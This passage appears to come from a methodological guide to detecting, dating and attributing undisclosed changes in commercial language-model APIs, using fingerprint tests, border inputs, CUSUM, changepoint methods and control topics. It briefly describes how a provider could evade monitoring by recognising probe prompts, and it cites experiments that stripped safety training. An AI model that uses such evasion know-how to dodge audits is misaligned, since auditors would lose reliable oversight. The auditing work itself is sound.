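With ten replies per prompt, the test caught a typical deliberate distortion about three times in four (median power 77.4%). The distortions included watermarks and quantization, which stores the weights at lower precision to save money. The test did much worse on TinyChange, probably because most of that benchmark's changes are so small. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues compared 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models with the weights Meta had released, and 11 didn't match.

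Gao and colleagues also fine-tuned a Llama model on 1,000 examples of computer code. After only one pass through the examples, the test could detect the change more than half the time using just the Wikipedia fragments, which were unrelated to code. This is good evidence that full fine-tuning on one subject also changes a model's output on others. A fingerprint alarm therefore doesn't show which subject the model was trained on, since training on either code or politics could alter how it continues a sentence about a bank.

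An even simpler approach measures general features of the writing. In *You've Changed*, Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) had models write thousands of invented reviews, news stories and tweets, and recorded features such as word count and emotional tone. They compared each feature across two collections of texts using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. Word count was one of the best features. When the researchers mixed texts from two OpenAI models, word count could usually distinguish collections of 11,000 texts in which the models' shares differed by only 3 percentage points.

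The method needs far more text than the others, and most of the models in the study were OpenAI models that the company has since retired. The study's most useful experiment on deliberate edits used Llama 3 70B. Dima and colleagues added a line to the system prompt that told the model to ignore the words that followed, "You are the darkest and saddest LLM ever". Individual book reviews looked normal, but across 3,000 reviews the average sentiment fell from 0.58 to 0.42 on a scale from −1 to 1, far too much to be chance. When the researchers replaced "darkest and saddest" with "brightest and happiest", the average also fell, to 0.48. An outsider could have detected either edit, but would have guessed the wrong instruction in the second case.

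A monitor can raise an alarm even when nobody has edited the model. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that takes each fingerprint by sending 800 short requests and converting the replies into lists of numbers. It compares the distributions of these numbers with a baseline and adds up the evidence from successive comparisons. In trials on a model the researchers hosted themselves, the monitor detected a new model version, a quantized copy and a change of serving software at the next hourly fingerprint. It needed 18 fingerprints to detect a reduction in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6.

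In December 2025, the monitor raised an alarm about a model at the host Parasail. Parasail confirmed that a machine had failed and that it had moved the model to another hardware provider. Providers rarely explain alarms, and this explanation had nothing to do with the model's answers on any subject. In November, the monitor had also tracked a version of the open model Kimi K2 at several hosts. Nearly every fingerprint triggered an alarm at DeepInfra, while none did at Moonshot, which created the model. An alarm at DeepInfra would have been almost worthless as evidence of an edit, because alarms were so frequent that one would probably have coincided with any given event.

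A tester can sometimes learn more by comparing the new outputs with those of known models. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) applies this to relays, intermediary services that pass requests on to a model, using 16 models from 10 families. Its method is meant to identify which model is answering and, when the relay mixes two, to estimate the share of requests that go to the substitute. This helps detect a swapped model, but it helps much less when a developer has slightly retrained its own model, because the closest match will usually still be the old version.

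### Prompts on which two tokens are tied

Text reveals less than log probabilities because each reply shows only the token that the software picked, and at low temperatures it picks the same one almost every time. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) gets around this with B3IT, a method that looks for "border inputs", which are prompts for which the two most likely tokens have almost equal probabilities.

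Suppose only two tokens are in contention. Let g be the gap between their logits, the raw scores that the model turns into probabilities, and let T be the temperature. The first token then has probability

p = 1/(1 + e^(−g/T))

At a tie, the gap g is 0 and p is 50%. Suppose an update moves g to 0.05. At temperature 1, p rises only to 51.2%, and a tester would need thousands of replies to be confident of the difference. At temperature 0.01, p rises to 99.3%, and a handful of replies would reveal the change. If g had started at 1, the same update would have had no visible effect at temperature 0.01, because the model would have chosen the leading token practically every time both before and after.

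The researchers prove a general version of this. For two tokens and a small update, their formula for the squared signal-to-noise ratio reduces to

SNR² = δ² × p(1 − p)/T²

where δ measures how strongly the update moves the gap. At a tie, p(1 − p) is 1/4 whatever the temperature, so the ratio grows without limit as T approaches zero. Away from a tie, p(1 − p) shrinks roughly like e^(−g/T), which is much faster than T² shrinks, so the ratio falls to zero. The researchers describe this as a phase transition, since detection becomes either very easy or nearly impossible. The theorem doesn't cover updates that move both tied tokens equally, for which δ is zero. A random change to the weights would almost never do that. A deliberate edit isn't random, though, and a developer who trained the model to keep its other answers the same could weaken the signal.

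Exact ties are common in practice, probably because of rounding and run-to-run variation, although they should not occur if logits can take any value. To find border inputs, a tester sends many very short prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keeps those that produce more than one answer. Chauvin and colleagues found at least one on 102 of 131 commercial endpoints, or 78%. The tester then samples each border input 50 times to record how often it produces each answer. In later checks, the tester requests three replies to each of five border inputs. If a prompt that used to give two answers equally often now gives only one, the model or something around it has probably changed.

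On an extended version of TinyChange with nine models, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9, with hourly checks costing about $2.20 a year. Model Equality Testing, run at temperature 0 to make the comparison fair, reached 0.88 at $67 a year. Log-probability tracking was still slightly better where it was available. One limitation of B3IT is that two endpoints on Amazon's service hid the model's reasoning, so the researchers couldn't see the first token it produced. Another is that border inputs rarely carry over from one model to another, so a tester may have to search for new ones after each change.

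Chauvin and colleagues checked 53 live endpoints once a day for 23 days. They counted a change only when the mixture of answers stayed close to the original for at least four days and then stayed far from it for at least four more. Eight endpoints met this condition, which is a rate of about 2.4 changes per endpoint per year. That is nearly three times the rate in the log-probability study, but the two studies used different endpoints and rules, so the higher figure doesn't show that changes became more frequent.

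One of the eight alarms has independent confirmation. The host Together AI redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512 on 29 January 2026, according to its changelog, so customers who kept using the old name got answers from a different model with twice as many weights. The researchers suggest that two more alarms, both for a DeepSeek model, may be related to a redirection that Together AI announced on 23 January. Those alarms were for the model on two other hosts, Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud, so the changelog is only weak support for them.

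### Edits that a fingerprint test misses

All of these tests work only if a change has effects beyond its own subject. Retraining usually has such effects, as the experiment with computer code showed. A new line in the system prompt usually does too, because the model reads it before every message, including "x". But TinyChange contains no edits to system prompts, so its scores don't show how reliably a tester would detect one.

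Suppose a provider adds a much narrower filter, which replaces any answer about a particular massacre with a refusal. When the tester sends "x", the filter has nothing to block, and the model returns the same token with the same probabilities as the day before. S stays within its usual range for as long as the filter is in place. Border inputs and Wikipedia fragments would also miss the filter unless one of them produced an answer about the massacre. The same tests would miss a router rule that applies only to medical questions, or a change to the list of sources the system searches for news about one country.

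The test also covers only the service the tester calls. The three incidents in 2025 in which Grok ran with a modified system prompt affected the version on X. Someone monitoring xAI's models through the API could have missed all three, even with a perfect test.

Some providers might evade a test on purpose. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) lists benchmark evasion as one way a provider could hide a substituted model. A host that received a lone "x" every hour could easily recognise the monitoring and answer from the old model. But a provider with a narrow filter doesn't need to evade the test, because the usual prompts never trigger the filter.

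A tester who finds a shift on one subject but gets no alarm from a fingerprint test therefore has no reason to dismiss the shift, and the combination may help locate the edit. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which uses Model Equality Testing on unofficial resellers of commercial models, warns that the test compares systems only on the samples it evaluates and can't certify that a reseller is serving the real model. Since the tester can choose any prompts, one remedy is to include some on sensitive subjects from the start. The tester could then easily detect a filter that began to replace those answers, but only on subjects included before the change.

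## How is a change on one subject detected and dated?

A fingerprint test can show that a provider has changed the model it serves, but a tester needs a topic series to find out whether the answers on one subject have changed. When comparing two releases, the tester only has to find out whether the answers differ, because any change would fall between them. With a year of weekly measurements of one model alias, the tester also has to find the date of any change, which takes different statistics.

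### Building a topic series

A topic series starts with a set of prompts that the tester writes once and never edits. If the wording changes over the months, the answers may change with it, and the scores won't show which change came first. A tester who thinks of a better question in the fourth month can use it only to start a second series.

The set needs many different questions, because asking a few repeatedly is no substitute. Each question should be asked in several wordings, since a word filter may block one and pass another. Kaplan's set of 30 questions in six wordings each is a reasonable size to copy. Some questions should be borderline ones that the model might answer or refuse, because small changes show there first. Others should be ones the model has always answered, because a slight general rise in caution would hardly affect them.

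In each session, the tester asks every prompt several times, each in a fresh conversation with the same temperature and search settings. The sessions should follow a regular schedule. Testers can date a change only to the interval between two sessions, which is a week if they test weekly.

The grader, which turns answers into scores, has to stay as fixed as the prompts. If the grader is a language model accessed through an alias, its provider may update it, making the scores jump even though the model under test hasn't changed. A written set of rules or an open model with saved weights avoids this problem. Human graders shouldn't know which release or date an answer comes from.

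The tester should keep the full text of every answer, with the time, the model identifier and any error message. The tester can then regrade the whole series if the grader turns out to be faulty, or measure something nobody thought of at the start, such as whether the model used to mention a particular court ruling.

Until the provider retires the old snapshot, the tester should run it alongside the new one, on the same day and with the same software, so that a fault in the tester's tools will usually affect both. The tester can also compare the old snapshot's new answers with its stored ones. If the old snapshot's answers have changed too, the new weights can't be the whole explanation.

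### Comparing two releases

Suppose a tester asks an old and a new snapshot 200 unrelated questions on one subject. The old one refuses 40 and the new one refuses 51. If the tester treats these as two separate samples, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 19% of the time, so it is no reason for suspicion.

But both snapshots received the same questions, which makes the comparison much more sensitive. Suppose both refused 37 of the questions, only the new one refused another 14, and only the old one refused another 3. Only the 17 questions on which they disagree help tell them apart. If the two snapshots were equally inclined to refuse, each disagreement would be like a fair coin toss, and 17 tosses split 14 to 3, or more unevenly, only 1.3% of the time.

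This is McNemar's test, which dates from 1947. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) adapts it to test whether a compressed model has become less accurate. The paper uses a one-sided version because it counts only losses of accuracy as evidence. This halves the p-value when the change goes in the expected direction. A tester who didn't predict the direction beforehand should use the two-sided version, as in the example.

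Their experiments also show that individual scores can change when the model doesn't. When they ran the same Llama model with 8 billion weights twice on 25,282 benchmark questions, 1.3% of the scores flipped between right and wrong. When they changed only the hardware or the serving setup, 2.4% to 2.8% flipped. The flips went about equally in both directions, and the test correctly detected no change in the model.

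The number of answers that flip is a poor guide to whether a model has shifted. Two compressed versions of the same Llama model flipped almost equally often, on 8.7% and 9.0% of the questions. The gains and losses cancelled out in the first, while accuracy fell by 0.79 percentage points in the second (p ≈ 0.00002). So a report that 9% of a model's answers on immigration have changed is of little use unless it also gives the direction of the changes.

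In a test for a suspected edit, it would be a mistake to drop the questions that a model always answers the same way, because a new rule or filter can reverse those answers. Kübler and colleagues recommend dropping questions that are unlikely to flip, since these cost money and add nothing to the test, but they were studying compression, which mostly disturbs answers that were already unsteady. They ran the unmodified model ten times on a benchmark of 12,032 questions and found 5,604 whose score never changed. The remaining questions accounted for 86 to 89% of the flips that two kinds of compression caused.

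The test assumes that the questions are independent, but paraphrases of the same question aren't independent of each other. If the 200 prompts were really 40 questions in five wordings, the 14 new refusals might come from only three questions, which would be weak evidence. To account for this, the tester can give each question a single score, such as the share of its wordings and repeats that the model refused, and then run a permutation test that swaps old and new scores question by question. Kübler and colleagues use a test of this kind for scores that aren't simply right or wrong.

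Even a tiny p-value doesn't rule out version noise, so the tester still has to ask whether the difference is unusually large.

### Adding up evidence week by week

An alias gives the tester a longer series with no obvious place to split it. Repeating an ordinary test every week doesn't solve this, because a 5% false-alarm rate per test gives a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year if the results are independent.

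Manufacturers faced the same problem when they inspected production lines. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, proposes monitoring deployed language models in much the same way. The tester chooses a score, such as the refusal rate, measures how it behaves during a reference period, and raises an alarm when a running statistic crosses a threshold. The article reports no experiments, but it builds on E. S. Page's cumulative sum (CUSUM) method, which has been in use since 1954.

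For refusals, CUSUM needs two rates, which the tester should fix in advance. One is the normal rate p₀, and the other is a higher rate p₁ that would be worth detecting. If the model refuses x of n prompts in a week, the evidence for the higher rate is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio:

L = x × ln(p₁/p₀) + (n − x) × ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀))

L is positive when the week's count is more probable at the higher rate, and negative when it is more probable at the normal one. The running sum is

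S(this week) = max(0, S(last week) + L)

If the sum could fall below zero, a year of normal weeks would build up a large negative total, and a real change would have to offset that total before anyone noticed it.

In an invented series, a tester sends 40 prompts a week. The normal refusal rate is 0.05, the rate worth detecting is 0.20, and the alarm threshold is 5. Each refusal adds 1.39 to the sum, and each answer subtracts 0.17.

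| Week | Refusals out of 40 | Evidence L | Running sum S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −3.8 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | −5.3 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | −2.2 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | −3.8 | 0 |
| 5 | 7 | +4.0 | 4.0 |
| 6 | 8 | +5.6 | 9.6 |
| 7 | 9 | +7.1 | 16.8 |

In week five the sum reaches about 4.0, just short of the threshold. In week six it reaches 9.6 and the alarm goes off. CUSUM also gives a first estimate of when the change began, which is the week after the sum was last at zero. Here that is week five, so the change happened between the sessions of weeks four and five.

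The choice of p₁ determines which changes the method detects quickly. In this setup the sum rises only in weeks with at least five refusals, so it rises on average only when the true rate is above about 11%. If the provider's update had doubled the rate from 5% to 10%, the sum would usually have fallen back to zero, and the alarm might have taken months.

A tester who cares about the smaller change can set p₁ to 0.10, but that change will still take longer to detect. *Data-Efficient Minimax Quickest Change Detection with Composite Post-Change Distribution* (2014) gives a lower bound on the average delay when false alarms are very rare. For this threshold, the bound is roughly 5 divided by the average evidence per week after the change. With 40 prompts, that is about one week for a rise to 20% and about six weeks for a rise to 10%.

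The example also detects only increases in refusals. To detect a decrease, the tester has to run a second sum with a lower p₁. Forty prompts a week are too few for this, because a model with a steady 5% refusal rate will refuse none of them in about one week out of eight.

### Correlated prompts and the threshold

A CUSUM alarm will go off eventually even if nothing changes, so testers judge a threshold by the average time to a false alarm. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), an article on the statistician Gary Lorden, describes his 1971 result that Page's method with a threshold of ln γ is close to optimal when this average has to be at least γ. A threshold of 5 therefore guarantees an average of at least e⁵, or about 148 weeks. In the example the actual average is roughly 1,200 weeks, because the sum is at zero most of the time and has to jump from there to the threshold at once.

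These figures assume that the 40 prompts are independent. Suppose they are ten questions in four wordings each, and the model always treats the four wordings alike, so refusals come in fours. One refused question in a week leaves the sum at zero, but two produce eight refusals and set off the alarm at once. With a 5% refusal rate for each question, two or more are refused in 8.6% of weeks. The average time to a false alarm falls from 1,200 weeks to 12, even though the refusal rate and the formula have not changed.

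The formula overstates the evidence here because it counts each question four times. The tester would have to raise the threshold from 5 to 20 to restore the guarantee of 148 weeks. At that threshold, the series in the example, which stood at 16.8 in week seven, would not yet have set off an alarm. Real paraphrases don't agree perfectly, so the right threshold for most topic series is between 5 and 20.

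Results can also depend on each other in other ways. For example, all the prompts in one session may reach the same faulty machine, and a temporary fault can then look like a change of policy. The formula can also set the threshold for detecting a change too high. If the model always refuses the same two prompts and never refuses the others, the weekly count is always 2, but the formula still allows for variation in it.

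In practice, setting the threshold from the series itself works better than using the formula. The tester first collects a reference period in which nobody suspects a change, then builds many artificial series from it by drawing whole questions and whole sessions at random, which keeps related answers together. None of these series contains a change, so every alarm in them is false. The tester raises the threshold until false alarms are as rare as they need to be. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* uses a simpler method based on a similar idea, comparing each endpoint with its own past variation.

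A short reference period weakens the evidence of a change. Eight refusals in 160 prompts over four weeks give an estimated refusal rate of 5%, but the true rate could easily be 3% or 9%. At 9%, 7 refusals in 40 prompts would not be unusual. A tester who starts measuring only after the first complaints has no reference period.

### Putting a date on the change

An alarm in week six shows that the rate probably rose at some point before the end of that week. Saha and Ramdas (2025), in *Post-detection inference for sequential changepoint localization*, point out that statisticians have worked a great deal on raising alarms quickly and very little on dating the change afterwards. Their method tests whether the data are compatible with each possible starting date up to the alarm. The dates that pass form a confidence set, such as "week four, five or six".

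They also prove that no method can guarantee that the set of dates contains the true one 95% of the time overall. A detector that is bound to give a false alarm eventually may stop before any change has happened, and then no date in the data is correct. A method can guarantee 95% only for the cases in which the change came before the alarm.

This method requires some knowledge of how the scores behave before and after the change. *Distribution-free changepoint localization after sequential change detection* (2026), by the same two researchers, removes that requirement. It assumes only that the order of the measurements carries no information within the period before the change or within the period after it. A refusal rate that rises gradually over several months violates this assumption.

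Saha and Ramdas also warn against waiting for the alarm and then applying a method designed for a complete data set. Those methods assume that the length of the series was fixed beforehand. After an alarm, the series ends where it does because the last few values were high, so the usual confidence intervals are no longer valid. A tester who decided at the outset to analyse exactly one year of data doesn't have this problem.

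For such a complete series, the standard approach is to split it into segments. Killick, Fearnhead and Eckley (2011), in *Optimal detection of changepoints with a linear computational cost*, describe an algorithm called PELT that looks for the division with the lowest total

(misfit of segment 1) + (misfit of segment 2) + … + β × (number of changes)

The misfit of a segment measures how badly a single constant rate describes it. Adding segments never makes the fit worse, so the penalty β is needed to keep the algorithm from finding a change every week. PELT works through the series from the start, stores the best division up to each point, and discards any date that can no longer be the latest change in the best division. This makes it fast on long series, and it still finds the best division. The speed matters for hourly measurements of hundreds of prompts, but hardly for 52 weekly scores.

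In the seven-week example, a split between weeks four and five reduces the misfit by 15.4, and a second split would reduce it by less than 1. A common choice of β, the Bayesian information criterion, sets a penalty of ln 7 for each of the two extra numbers that a change introduces (a new rate and a date), or 3.9 in all. PELT therefore finds one change, in the same place as CUSUM. If the prompts were really ten questions in four wordings each, the tester should divide the reduction by four. The result, 3.85, is just below the penalty, so PELT would find no change.

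When the result is that close, it depends on the choice of β. *Selective review of offline change point detection methods* (2018) describes an extension of PELT that solves the problem for a range of penalties. A change that appears under almost any reasonable penalty deserves more trust than one that appears at a single setting. PELT gives only the best division, so it doesn't show how much worse the neighbouring dates would be.

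Bayesian methods express that uncertainty directly. Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, keep a running probability for every possible "run length", meaning the time since the last change. When a new measurement arrives, each run either continues or ends, and the method updates the probability of each run length according to how well it predicted the new value. The method learns the rates before and after a change as measurements arrive, but it needs an initial assumption about how often changes happen. For British mining disasters from 1851 to 1962, for instance, Adams and MacKay assumed an average of 1,000 weeks between changes in the accident rate.

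In a simplified version with the two rates from the example and at most one change, this starting assumption matters a great deal after one unusual week but much less after two. If the tester expects about one change a year (1 in 50 each week), the probability that the rate has risen is 54% after week five and 99.7% after week six. If the tester expects one change in ten years, the probability is 10% after week five and 97% after week six.

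The same calculation gives a probability for each date. If the rate did rise by week six, and each week was equally likely beforehand, week five has a 96% probability of being the first week at the higher rate. This again assumes 40 independent prompts. If the evidence is divided by four, the probability falls to 48%, and most of the rest goes to weeks three, four and six. A tester should then consider all four weeks when comparing the date with the news.

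### Testing as the answers arrive

CUSUM works best when the tester knows what kind of change to expect, but often the change could take any form. For example, a model's average rating might stay the same while extreme answers in both directions replace moderate ones. *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) presents a test that checks for any difference in the distribution of scores. The tester can stop it at any time.

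The test works like a series of bets against the claim that the model hasn't changed. The tester starts with a wealth of 1. Each new prompt goes to both the old and the new model, and a grader scores the two answers from 0 to 1. A small neural network, trained only on earlier prompts, then gives each score a value φ, which is high if the score looks typical of the old model and low if it looks typical of the new one. The tester multiplies the wealth by a betting score:

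W(new) = W(old) × (1 + φ(old model's score) − φ(new model's score)) / e^ε

Suppose first that ε is zero. If the models behave identically, the two φ values are equal on average, so the wealth has no tendency to grow, whatever bets the network places. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the wealth ever reaches 1/α is then at most α. With α at 0.05, the tester declares a change when the wealth reaches 20. The chance of a false alarm is at most 5% over the whole sequence of prompts, even if the tester checks after every one.

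If the model has changed, the network gradually learns to tell the two models' scores apart, and the wealth grows. For example, if the network typically outputs 0.1 for the old model's score and −0.1 for the new one's, each prompt multiplies the wealth by 1.2, and 17 prompts are enough to reach 20.

The number ε is a tolerance for changes too small to matter. Dividing by e^ε reduces the tester's wealth at every bet, so the wealth tends to grow only if the difference between the models is larger than ε. With ε at 0.1, the same tester would need 37 prompts instead of 17.

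Richter and colleagues tried the test on three open models with 7 or 8 billion weights: Llama 3, Gemma 1.1 and Mistral 7B. They removed each model's safety training by fine-tuning it on unsafe answers and saved ten checkpoints along the way. They scored the replies with Perspective API, Jigsaw's tool for identifying toxic comments. With up to 2,000 prompts and no tolerance, the test detected almost 80% of the changes even for the checkpoints closest to the original Llama model, and it needed fewer prompts for those further away. When they compared each model with itself, using different random seeds, the false-positive rate stayed below 5%.

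These models are now several generations old, and a current commercial system may not have the same detection rate. The measured false-positive rate is also imprecise, because each figure comes from only 24 runs. Even zero false alarms in 24 runs would be compatible with a true rate above 10%, so the support for the 5% limit comes mainly from the theorem. The researchers also ran an ordinary test repeatedly, after every batch, and it gave two false alarms in 24 runs for two of the three models. This comparison illustrates the danger of repeated testing, but it has too few runs to measure that danger well.

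Another of their experiments is relevant to suspected edits because the test correctly detected changes that nobody had intended. They fine-tuned Llama 3 on five groups of tasks unrelated to toxicity, such as translation and mathematics, and toxicity rose in all five cases. When the tolerance was set to the difference made by changing only the sampling settings, the test flagged all five models every time. With a much higher tolerance, it mostly stopped flagging them.

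For a series of answers on one topic, the natural tolerance is the usual variation between releases, so that the test responds only to larger shifts. But the tester has to estimate that variation from earlier releases, and if the estimate is too low, the test will find a "significant" change in almost every update.

The test also needs many different prompts, because asking 40 fixed prompts 50 times each doesn't produce 2,000 independent comparisons. Richter and colleagues drew their prompts from a large public collection. If a grader's errors are random, they slow detection but don't prevent it. The researchers say the test isn't designed for highly isolated changes, such as one activated by a hidden trigger phrase. If a new instruction affects only questions about one politician, prompts about politics in general may include too few of those questions for the test's wealth to grow.

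### Three or four releases

Many suspicions of a change on one subject are based on much less data than any of these methods need. A tester may have one score for each of four releases, such as refusal rates of 4%, 6%, 19% and 21%, where a change between the second and third looks obvious. Fitting a change-point model to these scores adds nothing, because it has to estimate four unknowns from four numbers (the levels before and after the change, the amount of noise and the date).

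An apparent step across only a few releases can easily be due to chance. If four releases were interchangeable, all 24 orders of their scores would be equally likely. In 4 of those orders, the last two releases both score higher than either of the first two. The clearest step that four releases can show would therefore appear by chance one time in six, and more often if drops or steps at other points also counted. With three releases, the last would score highest by chance one time in three.

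The size of the jump contains more information than the order, but using it means assuming how releases normally vary. With two releases on each side and noise that follows a bell curve, the gap between the averages must be at least 4.3 times its standard error to reach the usual 5% level, compared with about 2 times in a long series. Even that threshold assumes the tester chose the dividing point in advance, which people who notice a jump and then test it haven't done. Collecting more answers from each release doesn't help much.

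A change is easy to date when the data come from named releases. If the answers differ between two fixed snapshots, the change came with the second one, and the provider has usually published its release date. The tester can compare the two snapshots with a paired test, then check whether the gap is large relative to those for other releases and other subjects. A change-point model is useful when there are dozens of measurements between releases, for example from an alias that someone queried every day. The tester has to start collecting such a series on a subject before anyone has reason to suspect an edit.

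## Is the shift confined to one subject, or is it one of many chance movements?

In the summer of 2025, four researchers began collecting topic series on hundreds of subjects, before anyone suspected an edit on any of them. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes their system, AI Watchman. It uses 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 421 topics, most of which come from the research topics of the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. AI Watchman sends a model the words "repeat after me:" followed by the text of a page, and counts a refusal if the reply contains a phrase such as "I can't repeat". The researchers planned to run it every two weeks on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 and on DeepSeek's chatbot.

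Refusals soon rose sharply on two topics. Between 18 August and 1 September, the share of pages on Israel's global image that GPT-4.1 refused rose from 20% to 60%, while GPT-5's refusals of Israel-related pages did not increase. On 2 September, GPT-5 refused 20% of the pages on abortion, up from none, and in the week of 8 September GPT-4.1 refused 30% of them. OpenAI had announced no change on either subject. Dai and colleagues suggest that it may have changed its policies without saying so, but the patterns could also come from randomness or other updates, they add.

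Anyone who follows 421 topics will see some of them jump. To judge these two, a tester needs to know how much comparable topics moved over the same weeks, and how large the biggest jump among all 421 would be by chance alone.

### Choosing control topics

A model's refusal rate can rise or fall on every subject at once. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) compared older and newer models from four families. The newer GPT and Claude models gave far fewer standard refusals than their predecessors, and the newer Pixtral model, from the French company Mistral, gave slightly fewer. The newer Qwen model, from the Chinese company Alibaba, gave more. A tester who compared the two Qwen models on only one subject could have mistaken this general rise for a deliberate change to that subject.

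Control topics can show a general rise in refusals only if the model already sometimes refuses them. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) asked models about political topics after giving them a short biography of an invented user. Llama 3.1 8B refused 29.7% of these requests. Its refusals were concentrated on Gaza, Indigenous rights, abortion and Ukraine, and were rare on climate, healthcare and gun control. If an update made this model a little more cautious about everything, its refusals on Gaza would rise noticeably while those on climate would hardly change, so Ukraine would be a much better control for Gaza than climate.

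Control prompts should also match the suspected ones in everything except the subject. Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate varied by 17 percentage points with the race of the invented user, so a tester who changed both the biography and the topic couldn't separate their effects. The Oversight Board avoided this problem by requesting the same kinds of flyer and poem for each country. Even a prompt's format can affect the results. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) tested whether packets of facts would close the gap between the scores from two versions of a grading model. Placebo packets in the same format also narrowed the gap, and the facts had no detectable extra effect.

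The best controls are close enough to the subject to share its ordinary causes of change, but unlikely to be affected by the suspected edit. AI Watchman groups Israel's global image with the global images of China, the United States and countries in general. Comparing these would show whether GPT-4.1 had become more cautious about foreign affairs as a whole. Pages about Judaism would be a riskier choice, because a new rule about Israel might easily affect them too. For abortion, the natural controls are other medical subjects. GPT-5 explained one of its refusals by citing "detailed medical instructions or dosages", and if it had become stricter about those, it should also have refused more often on pages about drugs.

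A control topic that moves slightly doesn't rule out a targeted edit. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, studied knowledge editing, which changes selected facts in a model's weights. They compared the edited model with the original on 135 groups of prompts about personality and behaviour, and in about 41 groups they found a difference that held on fresh prompts. Reasoning distillation, a much broader kind of retraining, produced such differences in about 108. The differences after knowledge editing were weak, with an average AUC of 0.63, where guessing scores 0.5. A genuine edit to the weights is therefore likely to disturb other subjects a little, so testers need to check whether the suspected subject moved far more than the controls.

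The tester should choose the control topics before looking at the results. Someone who chooses afterwards from a list of 421 topics can find a few on which the model's answers didn't change.

### Subtracting the controls' change

The usual way to combine a suspected topic with its controls is difference-in-differences, a method from economics:

DiD = (suspected topic after − before) − (control topics after − before)

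Suppose a model's refusal rate rises from 10% to 30% on the suspected topic, and from 12% to 18% on average across the controls. The difference-in-differences is 20 points minus 6, or 14 points. An update that raised refusals on every subject by 6 points would explain the other 6 points of the topic's rise.

The method assumes that without the edit, the suspected topic would have changed as much as the controls did. *Impact of ChatGPT on the writing style of condensed matter physicists* (2024) makes the same assumption when it compares how papers by non-native and native English speakers changed after ChatGPT's release. But native speakers can use ChatGPT too, and the estimate subtracts any effect this had on their papers. Similarly, if a rule about Israel also blocked some of the control pages, the difference-in-differences estimate would understate the rule's effect.

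Comparing subjects with different starting refusal rates can also mislead. An equally strong push toward refusal on every subject can raise the rate from 50% to 73% on a borderline subject but only from 2% to 5% on a safe one. Difference-in-differences would then show an effect of about 20 percentage points on the borderline subject, though nobody had targeted it. The tester can avoid this by choosing controls with a similar starting rate, or by comparing odds, the ratio of refusals to answers. In this example, the push multiplies the odds by about 2.7 on both subjects, so comparing odds shows no difference between them.

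If no single topic resembles the suspected one, the tester can build a synthetic control, a weighted blend of several topics that together followed the same course before the suspected change. *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024) does this for individual words, to test whether people began to say some of them more often after ChatGPT's release. It tracks the gap between each word and its synthetic control, and tests whether the slope of that gap changed at the release. It excludes words that appeared in fewer than twenty episodes a month, because their series were too noisy. The method needs many measurements from before the change. For GPT-4.1, the appendix to Dai and colleagues' paper lists only one round before the rise on Israel, so a synthetic control would have no earlier trend to match.

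Ordinary difference-in-differences needs only one earlier round. Dai and colleagues describe the topics related to Israel's global image as relatively stable over the two weeks, which leaves nearly all of the 40-point rise unexplained. GPT-4.1's overall refusal rate rose from 3.58% to 5.14%, multiplying the odds of a refusal by about 1.5. That factor would raise a topic's refusal rate from 20% to 27%, but the odds on the Israel topic rose sixfold.

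The overall figures are not perfectly comparable, because AI Watchman's round of 18 August covered only 2,650 of the usual 3,774 items. GPT-4.1 may have refused the missing items more often than the rest, in which case their absence accounts for part of the apparent general rise in refusals. Even so, the controls make it unlikely that GPT-4.1 had become more cautious about everything, but they don't show that the change on Israel was larger than chance would produce.

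### Placebo topics

Control topics also provide an estimate of version noise, because their movements show how far topics drift when nobody has targeted them.

The tester treats each control in turn as if it were the suspected topic, and calculates how much it changed relative to the others. Controls that serve this purpose are placebo topics. If nobody edited the suspected topic, it should be no more likely than any of them to have the largest change. The p-value comes from its rank:

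p = (1 + placebo topics that changed at least as much) / (1 + all placebo topics)

With Israel's three sister topics as placebos, the p-value can't be lower than 25%. With nineteen placebo topics it could be as low as 5%, and with AI Watchman's other 420 topics it could be as low as 0.24%.

Comparing against a larger number of topics is misleading if the topics are not alike. GPT-4.1 answers nearly every page on most of AI Watchman's topics, so a large jump on those topics was hardly possible. Including them as placebos would make any movement on a borderline topic look exceptional. A smaller group of topics with a similar number of pages and a similar starting rate gives a fairer test.

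The ranking is also meaningless if the tester picked the topic because it had moved the most, since one of the 421 topics always comes first. The test works if someone named the topic beforehand, perhaps because a former employee had described an instruction about it. Otherwise, the tester has to compare the largest jump in the suspected interval with the largest jumps in intervals in which nobody suspects an edit.

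AI Watchman had too short a history to show whether a jump was unusual. Its appendix lists three rounds for GPT-4.1, on 18 August, 26 August and 1 September, which give only two intervals. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) put more than 12,000 questions to 12 models almost every day from July to November 2024, and its researchers have published the answers. Someone who suspected a jump in those data could compare it with the largest jumps in dozens of other intervals.

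### Correcting for the number of topics

If nobody has edited a model and a tester applies a 5% test to each of 421 topics, about 21 will appear to have changed. The tester can allow for this with the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by 421. A topic then counts as changed only if its p-value is below 0.012%.

The true number of tests may be much larger, because Dai and colleagues could choose among models and dates as well as topics. Their appendix lists enough rounds for 12 before-and-after comparisons across GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek in two languages. Each comparison covers 421 topics, so they had about 5,000 changes in which to notice a striking one.

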